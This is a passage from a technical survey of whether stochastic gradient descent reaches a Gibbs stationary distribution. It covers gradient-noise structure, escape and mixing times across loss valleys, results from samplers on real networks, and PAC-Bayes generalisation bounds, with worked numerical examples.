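For a network with more weights than training examples, C cannot be a multiple of the identity, because it is an average over n examples with the mean subtracted and so has rank at most n − 1. With 50,000 images and 1.65 million weights, the noise acts in at most about 3% of the directions in weight space, and the temperature is zero in the rest.

Chaudhari and Soatto measured the rank of the gradient noise covariance in small networks trained on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The rank was between 0.3% and 2% of the number of weights, and the nonzero eigenvalues spanned a wide range. They define an implicit potential Φ as minus the temperature times the logarithm of the stationary density, so the density is a Gibbs distribution in Φ by construction. They prove that Φ equals the training loss if and only if the noise is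 isotropic. Otherwise, the places where SGD spends most of its time are displaced from the minima of the loss by an amount proportional to η/B.

They also argue that typical SGD trajectories contain closed loops if the part of the gradient not explained by Φ has zero divergence. To look for loops, they trained a small fully connected network on MNIST images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels for 100,000 epochs at a fixed step size, saving the weights after every epoch and discarding the first 1,000. Independent weight changes would have a flat frequency spectrum, but the changes between epochs had an excess of low frequencies. The weights also remained correlated over very long lags.

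The two measurements suggest a current, but neither isolates one. Slow relaxation in nearly flat directions produces long correlations even without a current, and a run that was still drifting could show extra low frequencies. Still, noise that doesn't line up with the curvature naturally produces loops, as the two-weight example shows.

*The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) reports related behaviour at a larger scale, in a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer image classifier) trained on ImageNet photographs. Long after its performance had converged, the network kept moving through weight space, and the distance travelled grew as a power of the number of steps, with an exponent different from that of ordinary diffusion. For linear regression, the paper solves the dynamics of the weights and their velocities exactly and finds that a modified loss and probability currents drive them. The modified loss is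 the stronger evidence against a Gibbs distribution in the training loss. A particle with inertia circulates in the plane of position and velocity even in thermal equilibrium, so a current in that plane is compatible with a Gibbs distribution over positions.

### Noise that changes with the weights

Mandt and colleagues' second assumption, constant noise, fails badly in models with symmetries. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and Ueda, 2023) studies diagonal linear networks, which multiply an input by a chain of weights. In the simplest case the output is uvx and the loss is (uvx − y)². Doubling u and halving v leaves the loss unchanged, so the minima form curves along which uv is constant.

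Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product uv. The gradient is then vg for u and ug for v, so a random error ζ in g kicks u by −vζ and v by −uζ, apart from the step size. To first order u² − v² does not change, because the two contributions cancel. To second order it changes by −(u² − v²)ζ². Averaging over minibatches gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2-v^2)=-\frac{\eta}{B}\,\mathrm{Var}(g)\,(u^2-v^2).$$

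With η/B = 0.001 and Var(g) = 1, the imbalance between u and v shrinks by a factor of e in 1,000 units of training time, or 10,000 steps at η = 0.1. Gradient descent without noise conserves the imbalance, and gradient descent with isotropic Gaussian noise diffuses along the curve of minima. SGD settles where |u| = |v|, so it does not visit all solutions of equal training loss with equal probability, which physicists call broken ergodicity. A Gaussian prior assigns zero probability to the set where |u| = |v|, so the KL divergence of SGD's limiting distribution from the prior is infinite, and no PAC-Bayes bound with such a prior applies to it directly.

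Ziyin and colleagues also trained a two-layer network with 200 hidden ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) on synthetic data. The norms of the two layers became approximately equal, and the gradient noise balanced between the layers as the theory predicts.

Even with a single weight v that multiplies an input x, the stationary distribution is not Gibbs, because the gradient noise grows with the distance from the minimum. For Gaussian inputs of variance 1, the exact stationary density found by Ziyin and colleagues falls as |v|^−(2 + B/(2η)) at large |v|. The exponent is −52 at η/B = 0.01, where the tail has no practical importance, and −3 at η/B = 0.5, where the variance is infinite. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* (2020) derives a similar power law near any one-dimensional minimum where the noise variance has a constant part and a part that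 grows with the squared distance.

Heavy tails in the weights can therefore arise from Gaussian gradient noise. Simsekli and colleagues (2019) went further and proposed that the minibatch gradients themselves have heavy tails. If their variance were infinite, the noise would accumulate into a process with sudden jumps instead of Brownian motion, and neither C nor an effective temperature would exist.

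Later evidence weighs against that proposal. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, prove that the measurement method behind it can classify Gaussian noise as non-Gaussian. *Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* presents evidence that the gradient noise has finite variance and is close to Gaussian. Li and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10 with minibatch noise replaced by Gaussian noise of the same covariance. Test accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 89.4% for SGD and 75.5% for gradient descent without noise. In this experiment, the shape of the noise beyond its covariance made little difference to accuracy. It does not test the long-run distribution, because the step size fell tenfold during the run.

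Noise can also vanish where a network fits perfectly. If every training example has zero gradient there, C is zero and SGD stops moving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case for networks that only multiply matrices, assuming that the layers are balanced and aligned with the target. Without label noise, the stationary distribution of each learned component collapses to a single point, and with label noise it is approximately Gibbs. In the paper's experiments, a diffusion whose noise depended on the weights described SGD more accurately than Langevin dynamics with isotropic noise.

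### When the steps are too large for a diffusion

Ignashin and colleagues replace the diffusion with the master equation, which gives the exact density at w after each step by summing over the earlier positions from which some minibatch leads to w. Expanding it to second order in η gives a discrete counterpart of the Fokker–Planck equation. Its spreading term contains the average squared minibatch gradient, which is the noise variance plus the square of the full gradient, whereas the diffusion keeps only the noise variance.

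In one dimension, let each minibatch have its own quadratic loss with random slope of variance d and random curvature of mean λ and variance Γ. The long-run variances are

$$\text{SGD: }\;\frac{\eta d}{\lambda(2-\eta\lambda)-\eta\Gamma},\qquad \text{diffusion: }\;\frac{\eta d}{2\lambda-\eta\Gamma}.$$

With λ = 1, Γ = 3.5 and η = 0.01, the stationary variances of SGD and the diffusion differ by half a per cent. At η = 0.5 the diffusion still has a finite variance of 2d, but the variance of SGD grows by 12.5% per step without limit. Adding the squared gradient to the diffusion's noise restores agreement at this order, so the mismatch comes more from the large step than from a general failure of stochastic differential equations.

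A second obstacle to a Gibbs distribution is harder to fix. Ignashin and colleagues find that, near a critical point, the variance of the weights settles in sharply curved directions but grows in proportion to the number of steps in nearly flat ones. This assumes that the gradient covariance is proportional to the Hessian plus a small constant. They measured the same pattern in vision and language models. A large network may therefore reach a stationary distribution in only a few directions on any practical timescale.

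Li and colleagues' test also depends on the squared gradient that the diffusion leaves out. Let G be the average squared norm of the full gradient once training has levelled off, and N the average total variance of the minibatch gradient. Their result applies to networks with normalisation layers, which make the output independent of the overall scale of the weights. They prove that if N/G is below 1/(F² − 1), the long-run averages of the squared weight norm, squared gradient norm and noise variance cannot all agree to within a factor F between SGD and the diffusion. For F = √2, which worked well in their experiments, the threshold is N/G = 1, so the noise variance must be at least as large as the squared gradient norm.

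The test also predicts, from a single run, that the linear scaling rule will fail once the batch grows by a factor of more than about F²(1 + N/G). For a run with B = 128 and N/G = 3, the limit at F = √2 would be a factor of 8, or a batch of 1,024. Li and colleagues compared such predictions with the final test errors of three image classifiers trained over a wide range of batch sizes, and found that the rule broke down close to where the condition predicted.

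The stochastic variance amplified gradient algorithm (SVAG) tests more directly whether SGD follows the diffusion. It draws two minibatches per step and combines their losses with weights (1 ± √(2l − 1))/2. The weights add up to 1, so the expected gradient is unchanged, and their squares add up to l, so the noise variance is l times larger. The step size is divided by l, so l = 1 is ordinary SGD, and the algorithm converges to the diffusion as l grows. On a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with B = 128 and η = 0.8, the accuracy curves for l from 1 to 32 nearly coincided. With B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, SVAG converged to a different curve from SGD, as the noise-to-gradient test had predicted.

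Agreement with the diffusion justifies using it, and hence the covariance equation near a minimum, at the batch sizes and step sizes of that experiment. It does not imply that the distribution is Gibbs, because the diffusion still contains the uneven, weight-dependent C(w).

The step size η can be a misleading measure of temperature even when it is moderate. In *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026), Ziyin, Ren and colleagues show that, to leading order, an algorithm with finite steps follows the loss plus η/4 times the squared length of its update direction. The extra term pushes training towards weights where the updates are small. They trained a two-layer transformer to reverse sequences of 16 tokens, then raised or lowered the step size fivefold. The larger step size produced smaller fluctuations in the updates, whereas in a linear model it produced larger ones.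 They trained the transformer with the Adam optimiser, which rescales each weight's step, so the experiment doesn't bear directly on plain SGD. But raising η may move a network to a different region of weight space as well as raising its temperature.

### Gibbs distributions with other energies

Azizian and colleagues rescue part of the Gibbs picture without a diffusion approximation or a quadratic loss. They consider SGD with a small constant step on a loss that grows to infinity far away and has finitely many connected sets of critical points (minima, saddles and maxima). To move from one set to another against the gradient, SGD needs a run of unlikely noise, and large-deviation theory gives the probability of the most likely such run as exp(−K/η) for some cost K. From these costs they compute an energy Eᵢ for each set i: the smallest total cost of a tree of transitions that leads from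 all the other sets to i. In the long run, the probability of finding SGD near set i is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{E_i+\text{small error}}{\eta}\right).$$

The step size acts as the temperature. Azizian and colleagues also prove that SGD is exponentially unlikely to be far from all critical sets, and that every saddle or maximum is exponentially less probable than some minimum.

For Gaussian noise of variance σ² in every direction, the energy is 2/σ² times the loss, and the formula reduces to the usual Gibbs weights. If η = 0.1 and σ² = 0.01, a minimum with loss 0.10 is e²⁰ times as probable as one with loss 0.11. With other noise, the minimum with the lowest energy may not have the lowest loss. Azizian and colleagues work out the case in which the noise variance is proportional to the loss, as Mori and colleagues found in deep networks. The energy gap between a minimum and the others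 then grows as the minimum becomes flatter, and depends on its depth only through a logarithm. Mori and colleagues' finding is in tension with Chaudhari and Soatto's observation that the eigenvalues of C barely changed between 20% and 100% of training. It matters which holds for a given network, because constant isotropic noise gives a density exponential in the loss, while noise proportional to the loss gives a power law.

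Two limitations matter for generalisation bounds. Azizian and colleagues assume noise in every direction, which minibatches cannot supply when the weights outnumber the examples. Their result also ranks minima only to leading order as η tends to zero, and at that order the width of a minimum has no effect if the noise is isotropic. Width matters in a Gibbs distribution at a realistic temperature, where a minimum that is ten times more sharply curved in 1,000 directions loses a factor of e¹¹⁵¹ in probability, far more than the factor of e²⁰ from the difference in loss. The paper's numerical illustration does not test the ranking, because all four minima of its two-dimensional test function have zero loss.

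Networks with normalisation layers allow a different correction. Since the loss depends only on the direction of the weight vector, its length r enters the dynamics only through an effective step size η/r². Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, model the noise as isotropic on the sphere of directions, with variance σ². With d weights and weight decay of strength λ, the length settles at a fixed value, and the directions follow a Gibbs distribution with temperature

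$$T=\sqrt{\frac{\eta\lambda\sigma^2}{2(d-1)}}.$$

Because σ² is proportional to 1/B, this temperature is proportional to √(ηλ/B), so doubling the step size raises it by 41% instead of 100%. For ordinary weights, weight decay sets the width of the prior. Here, stronger decay shortens the weight vector, which increases the effective step size and raises the temperature. If we treat λ as the pressure p and r²/2 as the volume V, the variables obey the ideal gas law, pV = RT, with R = (d − 1)/2.

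Sadrtdinov and colleagues confirmed the correspondence in simulations with isotropic noise. They also tested how the entropy of the stationary distribution, a measure of its spread, varies with step size and weight decay in trained networks, and reported close agreement with the theory. This supports the predicted trend but does not establish the exponential form for real minibatch noise, because distributions that are far from Gibbs can have the same entropy.

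### What to measure in a real run

The following measurements provide much of the evidence needed to judge whether the Gibbs form is a fair approximation for a particular run. U is the training loss plus the weight-decay term.

1. **Stationarity.** Hold the step size, batch size and weight decay fixed, and save the weights at regular intervals. The training loss and the weight norm should level off, and the squared distance between two snapshots should stop growing as the time between them increases. If it keeps growing, some directions have not reached a stationary distribution.
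2. **Noise against gradient.** Compute the squared norm of the full gradient, G, and the total variance of the minibatch gradient, N, at several snapshots. If N/G is below about 1, the diffusion approximation is unreliable and so is any temperature derived from it.
3. **Evenness of the noise.** Project the per-example gradients onto the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian and onto some random directions. In each direction the variance C gives a temperature ηC/(2B), and for a Gibbs distribution these should agree. For SGLD, add the injected temperature 1/β to each.
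4. **Response to the loss.** For any Gibbs distribution that vanishes far out, integration by parts shows that the average of wᵢ∂U/∂wⱼ is 1/β when i = j and zero otherwise, with no need for a quadratic loss. Estimate these averages over the snapshots for a few dozen directions, measuring each wᵢ from its mean. In the two-weight example, isotropic noise gives 0.005 in both diagonal entries. Noise proportional to the Hessian gives 0.005 and 0.05. Correlated noise gives 0.005 twice, but off-diagonal entries of 0.0045 and 0.00045.
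5. **Currents.** For pairs of directions, compare the average of wᵢ now times wⱼ a little later with the average of wⱼ now times wᵢ a little later. In equilibrium they are equal. In the correlated example, at a lag of 0.1 units of training time, they are 0.00017 and 0.00041.
6. **Change of temperature.** Repeat the run with η/B halved. The diagonal averages in step 4 should halve too. In a normalised network with weight decay, the temperature of the directions should instead fall by a factor of about √2.

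The entropy production rate summarises the currents in one number. It is the KL divergence, per unit of time, between the process run forwards and the same process run backwards. It is zero only in equilibrium, and in the correlated example it is 2.5 nats per unit of training time. *Identifiable learning of dissipative dynamics* (Zhu, Soh and colleagues, 2025) estimates it by fitting a neural network model to recorded trajectories. The paper reports that, for SGLD, the rate fell as the batch size grew and then levelled off, and that the sampling error followed the same trend. A low rate does not by itself establish that the distribution is right, since noise proportional to the Hessian gives a rate of zero and the wrong distribution.

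None of these measurements has an agreed threshold. They can easily show that the distribution is not Gibbs, but because they sample only some directions, they cannot prove that the whole distribution is. If it is not, the direct remedy is to inject Gaussian noise strong enough to dominate the minibatch noise in its noisiest direction. This turns the algorithm into SGLD and raises the temperature in every other direction too.

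## Estimating how long training takes to reach the stationary distribution

With enough injected noise and small enough steps, SGLD has a stationary distribution close to the Gibbs distribution. A training run usually starts at random weights and approaches that distribution gradually, a process called mixing. A bound for the Gibbs distribution applies to a real run only if the run is long enough to mix. Mixing within a single valley of the loss takes a modest amount of time that is easy to calculate, but crossing between valleys can take longer than any practical training run.

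### How fast the KL divergence falls

Let p be the density of the weights at time t, G the Gibbs density and U the training loss plus weight decay. The probability current of Langevin dynamics equals −(p/β)∇ln(p/G). Putting this into the Fokker–Planck equation and integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,G)=-\frac1\beta\int p\,\left\|\nabla\ln\frac pG\right\|^2dw.$$

The right-hand side is never positive, so the divergence never grows. The integral measures how steeply the ratio p/G varies where the weights are likely to be. If the ratio is nearly constant there, the divergence barely decreases, even if p is far from G elsewhere.

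A log-Sobolev inequality rules out stalling. The Gibbs distribution satisfies one with constant α if, for every density p,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,G)\le\frac{1}{2\alpha}\int p\,\left\|\nabla\ln\frac pG\right\|^2dw.$$

Combining the two formulas shows that the divergence shrinks at a rate of at least 2α/β, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,G)\le \mathrm{KL}(p_0\,\|\,G)\,e^{-2\alpha t/\beta}.$$

Raginsky and colleagues use the same result with the constant inverted, c = 1/α.

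If βU has curvature of at least K in every direction, then α is at least K. In a quadratic valley whose smallest curvature is a, α = βa and the decay rate is 2a at any temperature. For a convex training loss with weight decay of strength λ/β, α is at least λ. For logistic regression on CIFAR-10 with λ = 256 and β = 50,000, starting from the prior, the initial divergence is at most β times the average initial loss. This bound is about 115,000 nats if that loss is ln 10, the value for uniform guessing. The divergence then falls by at least a factor of e every 98 units of training time, and drops below 0.01 nats within about 1,590 units. At η = 0.01, that is about 159,000 steps, or 318 passes through the data with minibatches of 100.

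### Why several valleys slow mixing

Suppose the loss has two equally deep, equally wide valleys, and a run has explored only the left one. The density of its weights is twice the Gibbs density on the left and zero on the right, so the KL divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. The ratio p/G changes only at the ridge between the valleys, where the Gibbs distribution has a probability of order exp(−βΔ) for a ridge of height Δ. The integral is therefore exponentially small in β, but the divergence is still ln 2, so the inequality can hold only if α is exponentially small in β too.

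The double well U(x) = h(x² − 1)² makes this concrete. It has minima at −1 and 1, with curvature 8h, and a ridge of height h at 0, with curvature −4h. In 1940 the physicist Hendrik Kramers derived the rate at which thermal noise carries a particle over such a ridge. For Langevin dynamics, when βh is well above 1, the rate is

$$\kappa\approx\frac{\sqrt{8h\cdot4h}}{2\pi}\,e^{-\beta h}=0.90\,h\,e^{-\beta h}.$$

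With h = 0.01, a small bump in a training loss, a run settles within one valley in about 12.5 units of time, or 1,250 steps at η = 0.01. The average time to cross to the other valley is 1/κ:

| β | βh | Average crossing time | Steps at η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5 | 1.6 × 10⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁶ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2.4 × 10⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁸ |
| 2,000 | 20 | 5.4 × 10¹⁰ | 5.4 × 10¹² |
| 50,000 | 500 | 10²¹⁹ | 10²²¹ |

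Any imbalance between the valleys decays at rate 2κ, so α is at most 2βκ. At β = 1,000 this upper bound is 0.0008, compared with 80 for a single quadratic valley of the same curvature.

A large number of weights d can make α small in two ways. First, the only route between two valleys may be a narrow passage. If the passage is half as wide as the valleys in each of 100 directions, it holds a fraction of the probability of order 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰, even if the loss is no higher there. Second, a larger d requires a lower temperature to reach the same loss. In a quadratic valley, the average loss of the Gibbs distribution is d/(2β) above the minimum, so getting within ε of the minimum requires β of at least d/(2ε). The exponential in Kramers's formula is then at most exp(−dΔ/(2ε)), which shrinks exponentially with d if the barrier height Δ stays fixed.

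### Escape under minibatch noise

Kramers's formula assumes noise of constant strength. For plain SGD on the squared loss, Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive a different law. Near a minimum, they approximate the covariance of the minibatch gradient as 2L̂/B times the Hessian, so the kicks get stronger as a run climbs. They then change the time variable so that it advances in proportion to the loss. In the new time the noise is constant, and the run descends ln L̂ instead of L̂. The escape rate is approximately

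$$\kappa\approx\frac{\sqrt{a\,|a_s|}}{2\pi}\left(\frac{\hat L_s}{\hat L_*}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta a}+1-\frac q2\right)},$$

where L̂\* and L̂ₛ are the losses at the minimum and the saddle, a and aₛ are the curvatures there along the escape path, and q is the number of directions in which the minimum is appreciably curved.

Escape time here depends on the ratio of the losses, whereas under Langevin dynamics it depends on their difference. With B = 10, η = 0.01, a = 10 and q = 10, the exponent is −96. Climbing from a loss of 0.10 to 0.11 then slows escape by a factor of about 9,400, and climbing from 0.01 to 0.02 slows it by a factor of 8 × 10²⁸. Both barriers have height 0.01, so they would slow escape equally under Langevin dynamics. *Dynamic of Stochastic Gradient Descent with State-Dependent Noise* had already found a polynomial dependence on barrier height in a one-dimensional model.

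Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network with ten hidden units that separated even from odd MNIST digits. They trained it to a loss of about 0.035, then measured how long SGD took to exceed various loss thresholds, averaged over 100 runs. The times followed a power law whose exponent matched the theory with q = 9. However, the Hessian gave only a rough estimate of q, about 10, and they chose 9 because it fit. The experiment also measured how long SGD took to climb a valley wall, not to cross into another valley. Even so, the result is a reason not to apply Langevin escape times to ordinary SGD.

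### From the Gibbs distribution to new data

Raginsky and colleagues turned mixing into a guarantee for SGLD on losses with many valleys. They make five assumptions:

1. The loss of each example is non-negative, and its value and gradient at w = 0 are bounded.
2. The gradient of each example's loss changes by at most M times the distance moved.
3. The loss is dissipative: w·∇ℓ(w, x) ≥ m‖w‖² − b for some m > 0 and b ≥ 0.
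4. The mean squared error of the minibatch gradient is at most a constant δ < 1 times a quadratic function of ‖w‖. Minibatches of B examples drawn with replacement give δ = 1/B.
5. The initial weights have a bounded, positive density with very thin tails, such as a Gaussian with variance below 1/2.

Weight decay ensures that the third assumption holds if the rest of the loss has a bounded gradient. Deep networks generally violate the second assumption, because the gradient of a product of weights can change faster and faster as the weights grow.

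The guarantee concerns the excess risk, the expected loss on new data minus the lowest value that any weights achieve. Let w_k be the weights after k steps and w_G a draw from the Gibbs distribution. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb E L(w_k)-\min L=&\;\big[\mathbb E L(w_k)-\mathbb E L(w_G)\big]\\&+\big[\mathbb E L(w_G)-\mathbb E\hat L(w_G)\big]\\&+\big[\mathbb E\hat L(w_G)-\min L\big].\end{aligned}$$

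The first bracket is the cost of not having reached the Gibbs distribution. The second is the generalisation gap of the Gibbs distribution. The third measures how close a Gibbs draw comes to optimal. Up to constants and logarithms, the theorem bounds the sum by

$$\frac{\beta(\beta+d)^2}{\lambda_*}\left(\delta^{1/4}\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\varepsilon\right)+\frac{(\beta+d)^2}{\lambda_*n}+\frac{d\ln(\beta+1)}{\beta},$$

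with one term for each bracket. It needs a sufficiently small ε, a step size of at most (ε/ln(1/ε))⁴ and a number of steps of order

$$k\sim\frac{\beta(\beta+d)}{\lambda_*\varepsilon^4}\ln^5\frac1\varepsilon.$$

Raginsky and colleagues bound the first bracket by comparing SGLD with the continuous motion. The distance between the two can grow linearly with training time, while the continuous motion approaches the Gibbs distribution exponentially fast. They therefore choose a training time long enough for the continuous motion to get close to the Gibbs distribution, and then a step size small enough to keep SGLD close to the continuous motion over that time.

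The uniform spectral gap λ\* is the smallest ratio of the Gibbs average of ‖∇g‖² to the Gibbs average of g², over all training sets and all functions g of the weights whose Gibbs average is zero. A function equal to +1 in one valley and −1 in another varies a great deal but has almost no slope where the probability is concentrated, so a second valley makes λ\* tiny. In general, Raginsky and colleagues show only that 1/λ\* is at most exponential in β + d. They note that exponential growth in β is unavoidable when the loss has several minima, but exponential growth in d is not. With this bound, the best β is of order ln n. The excess risk then falls only as 1/ln n, and the number of steps grows exponentially with d.

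The rate is useless for a real network even with a generous spectral gap. With d = 1.65 million, β = n = 50,000 and λ\* = 1, and ignoring the hidden constants, the second term is 6 × 10⁷ and the third is about 360, while uniform guessing among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. A bound on the generalisation gap alone drops the third term but keeps the second. The theorem's lasting contribution is to separate the part of the error that depends on mixing from the rest.

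### Two results from 2026

Another weakness of that theorem is the term with δ, which does not shrink with the step size. Raginsky and colleagues suggest minibatches of at least 1/η examples to offset it. For ε = 0.01 the largest allowed step is 2 × 10⁻¹¹, so the minibatch would need 4.5 × 10¹⁰ examples. Paulin and Whalley proved in October 2026 that, for a loss with a single valley, a fixed minibatch size is enough. Let U have curvature between a_min > 0 and a_max in every direction, and let W be the Wasserstein distance between the stationary distribution of SGLD and the Gibbs distribution. This is the root-mean-square distance between their samples when one pairs them as closely as possible. In the units used here, their bound is

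$$\sqrt{\beta a_{\min}}\;W\le12\,\eta\,a_{\max}\sqrt d+\min\left(\frac{\eta\beta s_4^2}{2},\;\sqrt{2\eta\beta}\,s_2\right),$$

where s₂ is the root-mean-square size of the minibatch error and s₄ is the fourth root of its average fourth power.

Both terms vanish as the step size does. With 1,000 weights, curvatures from 1 to 10, η = 0.001, β = 50,000 and minibatch errors of total variance 0.1 spread over many directions, they are about 3.8 and 2.5, while the typical distance of a Gibbs sample from the centre is at most 32 in the same units. The distance to the stationary distribution shrinks by at least a factor of e every 2/(ηa_min) steps, which is 2,000 steps here. If only the variance of the minibatch errors is known, the guaranteed error shrinks only as the square root of η, and Paulin and Whalley show that no better rate holds for all such errors. The result does not cover a loss with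 several valleys.

When the loss has several valleys, lowering the temperature during training can help. Ozgul, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization*, study SGD with Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions, which gives an inverse temperature of β = 2/η. They consider losses that, after a rotation of the coordinates, are sums of functions of a few coordinates each. They prove that for some of these losses, SGD with a fixed step size of order ε/d needs a number of steps exponential in d to get within ε of the minimum. With a suitable decreasing step-size schedule, it gets there with probability at least 2/3 in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

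The large early steps let the run cross barriers while the temperature is high. As the temperature falls slowly, each phase starts with roughly the right share of probability in every valley, so few further crossings are needed. Because this avoids the worst start, with all the probability in the wrong valley, Ozgul and colleagues can replace the spectral gap with a weaker condition that depends on the quality of the start. However, a neural network's loss does not split into independent parts, and the proof for SGD also assumes that spectral properties of the continuous motion carry over to discrete steps. The theorem therefore explains how learning-rate decay could help, but does not show that it makes networks mix.

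### What samplers find in real networks

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov et al., 2021) is the most compute-intensive test of mixing in a neural network. It used full-batch Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 of Google's TPU chips to sample a 20-layer network at β = n on 40,960 CIFAR-10 images. Each of the three chains produced 290 draws, with 70,248 gradient evaluations per draw. The total computation equalled more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

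They judged mixing by R̂, the variance of the samples pooled from all chains divided by the average variance within a chain. A value near 1 means that each chain varies about as much as the pooled samples. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10, and for 98% in a second network that classified film reviews. For some individual weights it was very large, so the chains were sampling different distributions over weights.

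Part of that discrepancy may be harmless. Reordering the hidden units of a layer leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 256 units has 256! equivalent copies of every solution. A chain that explores one copy perfectly and never visits the others is ln(256!), or about 1,167 nats, from the Gibbs distribution in KL divergence, but its predictions have the same distribution as under the Gibbs distribution. The generalisation gap depends on the weights only through the predictions, so it is enough for the predictions to mix.

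Even the predictions did not mix fully. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) re-examined the published chains and found that all three gave the same answer on 90% of the CIFAR-10 test images, but on fewer than 60% of images with some kinds of corruption. Artificial chains made by resampling a single chain agreed on more than 94% of images in every case, so the limited number of draws does not explain the disagreement.

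More recent work uses minibatches to reach larger networks. *Controlled Langevin dynamics for sampling of feedforward neural networks trained with minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that measures the minibatch noise in each weight, counts it towards the noise that the temperature requires, and injects only the rest. The algorithm also gives the weights momentum, and slows any weight whose minibatch noise becomes too large a share of the total. The paper tests it on synthetic classification tasks, using networks of 11,160, 101,610 and 1,006,110 weights with five training examples per weight.

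On the smallest network, the average loss, weight norm and training error agreed with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to within about 2%, with slightly larger errors in the loss at low temperatures, where runs got trapped in local minima. Both samplers started from the same trained weights, so both could have missed other low-loss regions despite agreeing. On the largest network, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo barely moved from its starting point in the time allowed, so there was no exact answer for comparison. Only the new algorithm and preconditioned SGLD, which rescales each weight's step, reached a steady state. At β = 10⁶, or 0.2n, their average squared weight norms differed by about 30%, so at least one of them was not sampling the Gibbs distribution accurately.

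A chain can also mix well but converge to the wrong distribution. *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA* (Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2023) analyses chains that use a minibatch in the Metropolis test to save computation. These chains converge to a surrogate distribution whose statistical accuracy depends on the minibatch size instead of the sample size n. Adding a correction term to the loss brings the surrogate closer to the Gibbs distribution as n grows. In a regression task with 10,401 weights, the corrected sampler predicted better than the uncorrected one and gave tighter uncertainty estimates.

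Uneven gradient noise causes a similar bias. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise to the gradients of ten-dimensional test distributions. On the curved Rosenbrock distribution, the squared bias of SGLD was 0.005 with noise equal in all directions and between 0.074 and 0.085 with three kinds of uneven noise. On a funnel-shaped distribution, however, one kind of uneven noise gave less bias than even noise.

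### Signs of poor mixing

A finite run cannot prove that a chain has mixed, but it can show that the chain has not, for example when a running average still drifts. Izmailov and colleagues discarded increasing numbers of early draws and measured the accuracy of the rest. For the film reviews, discarding ten draws was enough, while on CIFAR-10 the accuracy kept rising slowly until they had discarded about 50.

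Bieringer and colleagues suggest plotting the training loss and waiting for it to level off, but this is a weak test when the loss has several valleys. In the double well at β = 1,000, the loss levels off after a few thousand steps, while crossing from one valley to the other takes 240 million. Test error can also mislead. In one of Zambon and colleagues' low-temperature runs (β = 10⁷, or about 2n), the test error fell to a minimum and then rose towards a higher steady value. Stopping at the minimum would have given a smaller generalisation gap than the stationary distribution has.

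Disagreement between chains is a second symptom. If one chain starts in each valley of the double well at β = 1,000, the variance of x is 0.0125 within each chain and about 1.01 when pooled, so R̂ is about 81. R̂ for the loss is 1, because the valleys are equally deep. R̂ is therefore worth computing for several predictions and weights as well as the loss.

R̂ fails if both chains start in the same valley, because their statistics match even though both miss half the probability. Detecting dependence on the start requires runs with different starts, such as one from random weights and one from a trained minimum. The loss should fall to the stationary value in the first run and rise to it in the second. Zambon and colleagues compared three random starts on their largest network at two temperatures and offered the result as proof of equilibrium, but they tracked only the loss and the error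 rates.

Many practitioners now run a chain from each of several trained networks and pool the samples, as Sommer and colleagues do. This covers more valleys but does not sample them in proportion to their Gibbs probabilities. If ten chains stay in ten different valleys, each valley gets a tenth of the samples, even if one is e²⁰ times as probable as another under the Gibbs distribution.

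## Bounding the generalisation gap of a Gibbs distribution

Once a run has mixed, its weights are a random draw from the Gibbs distribution, regardless of the run's history. PAC-Bayes theory gives a bound of order √(β/n) on the generalisation gap of such a draw. An exact formula for the average gap improves this to order β/n when the training loss is bounded and is also the loss measured on new data.

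### PAC-Bayes bounds, on average and for one draw

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Alquier's *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) traces the theory to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson's analysis of a Bayesian estimator and credits McAllester with the first PAC-Bayes bounds.

The set-up needs a prior π, n ≥ 8 independent examples from one source, and a loss between 0 and 1, such as the error rate. Let p(w) be the training error of weights w, q(w) the true error, and Δ(w) = q(w) − p(w) the gap. Choose a small probability of failure δ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every distribution ρ over weights satisfies

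$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\rho}[\Delta(w)]\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The distribution ρ may depend on the training data in any way. With n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the logarithm is 10.7 nats, so the bound on the average gap is 0.071 for a divergence of 500 nats and 0.22 for 5,000 nats.

This form controls the average over many draws from ρ. Someone who trains one network wants a guarantee for that network, and the single-draw form provides it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set and the draw of w from ρ,

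$$\Delta(w)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{\rho(w)}{\pi(w)}+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

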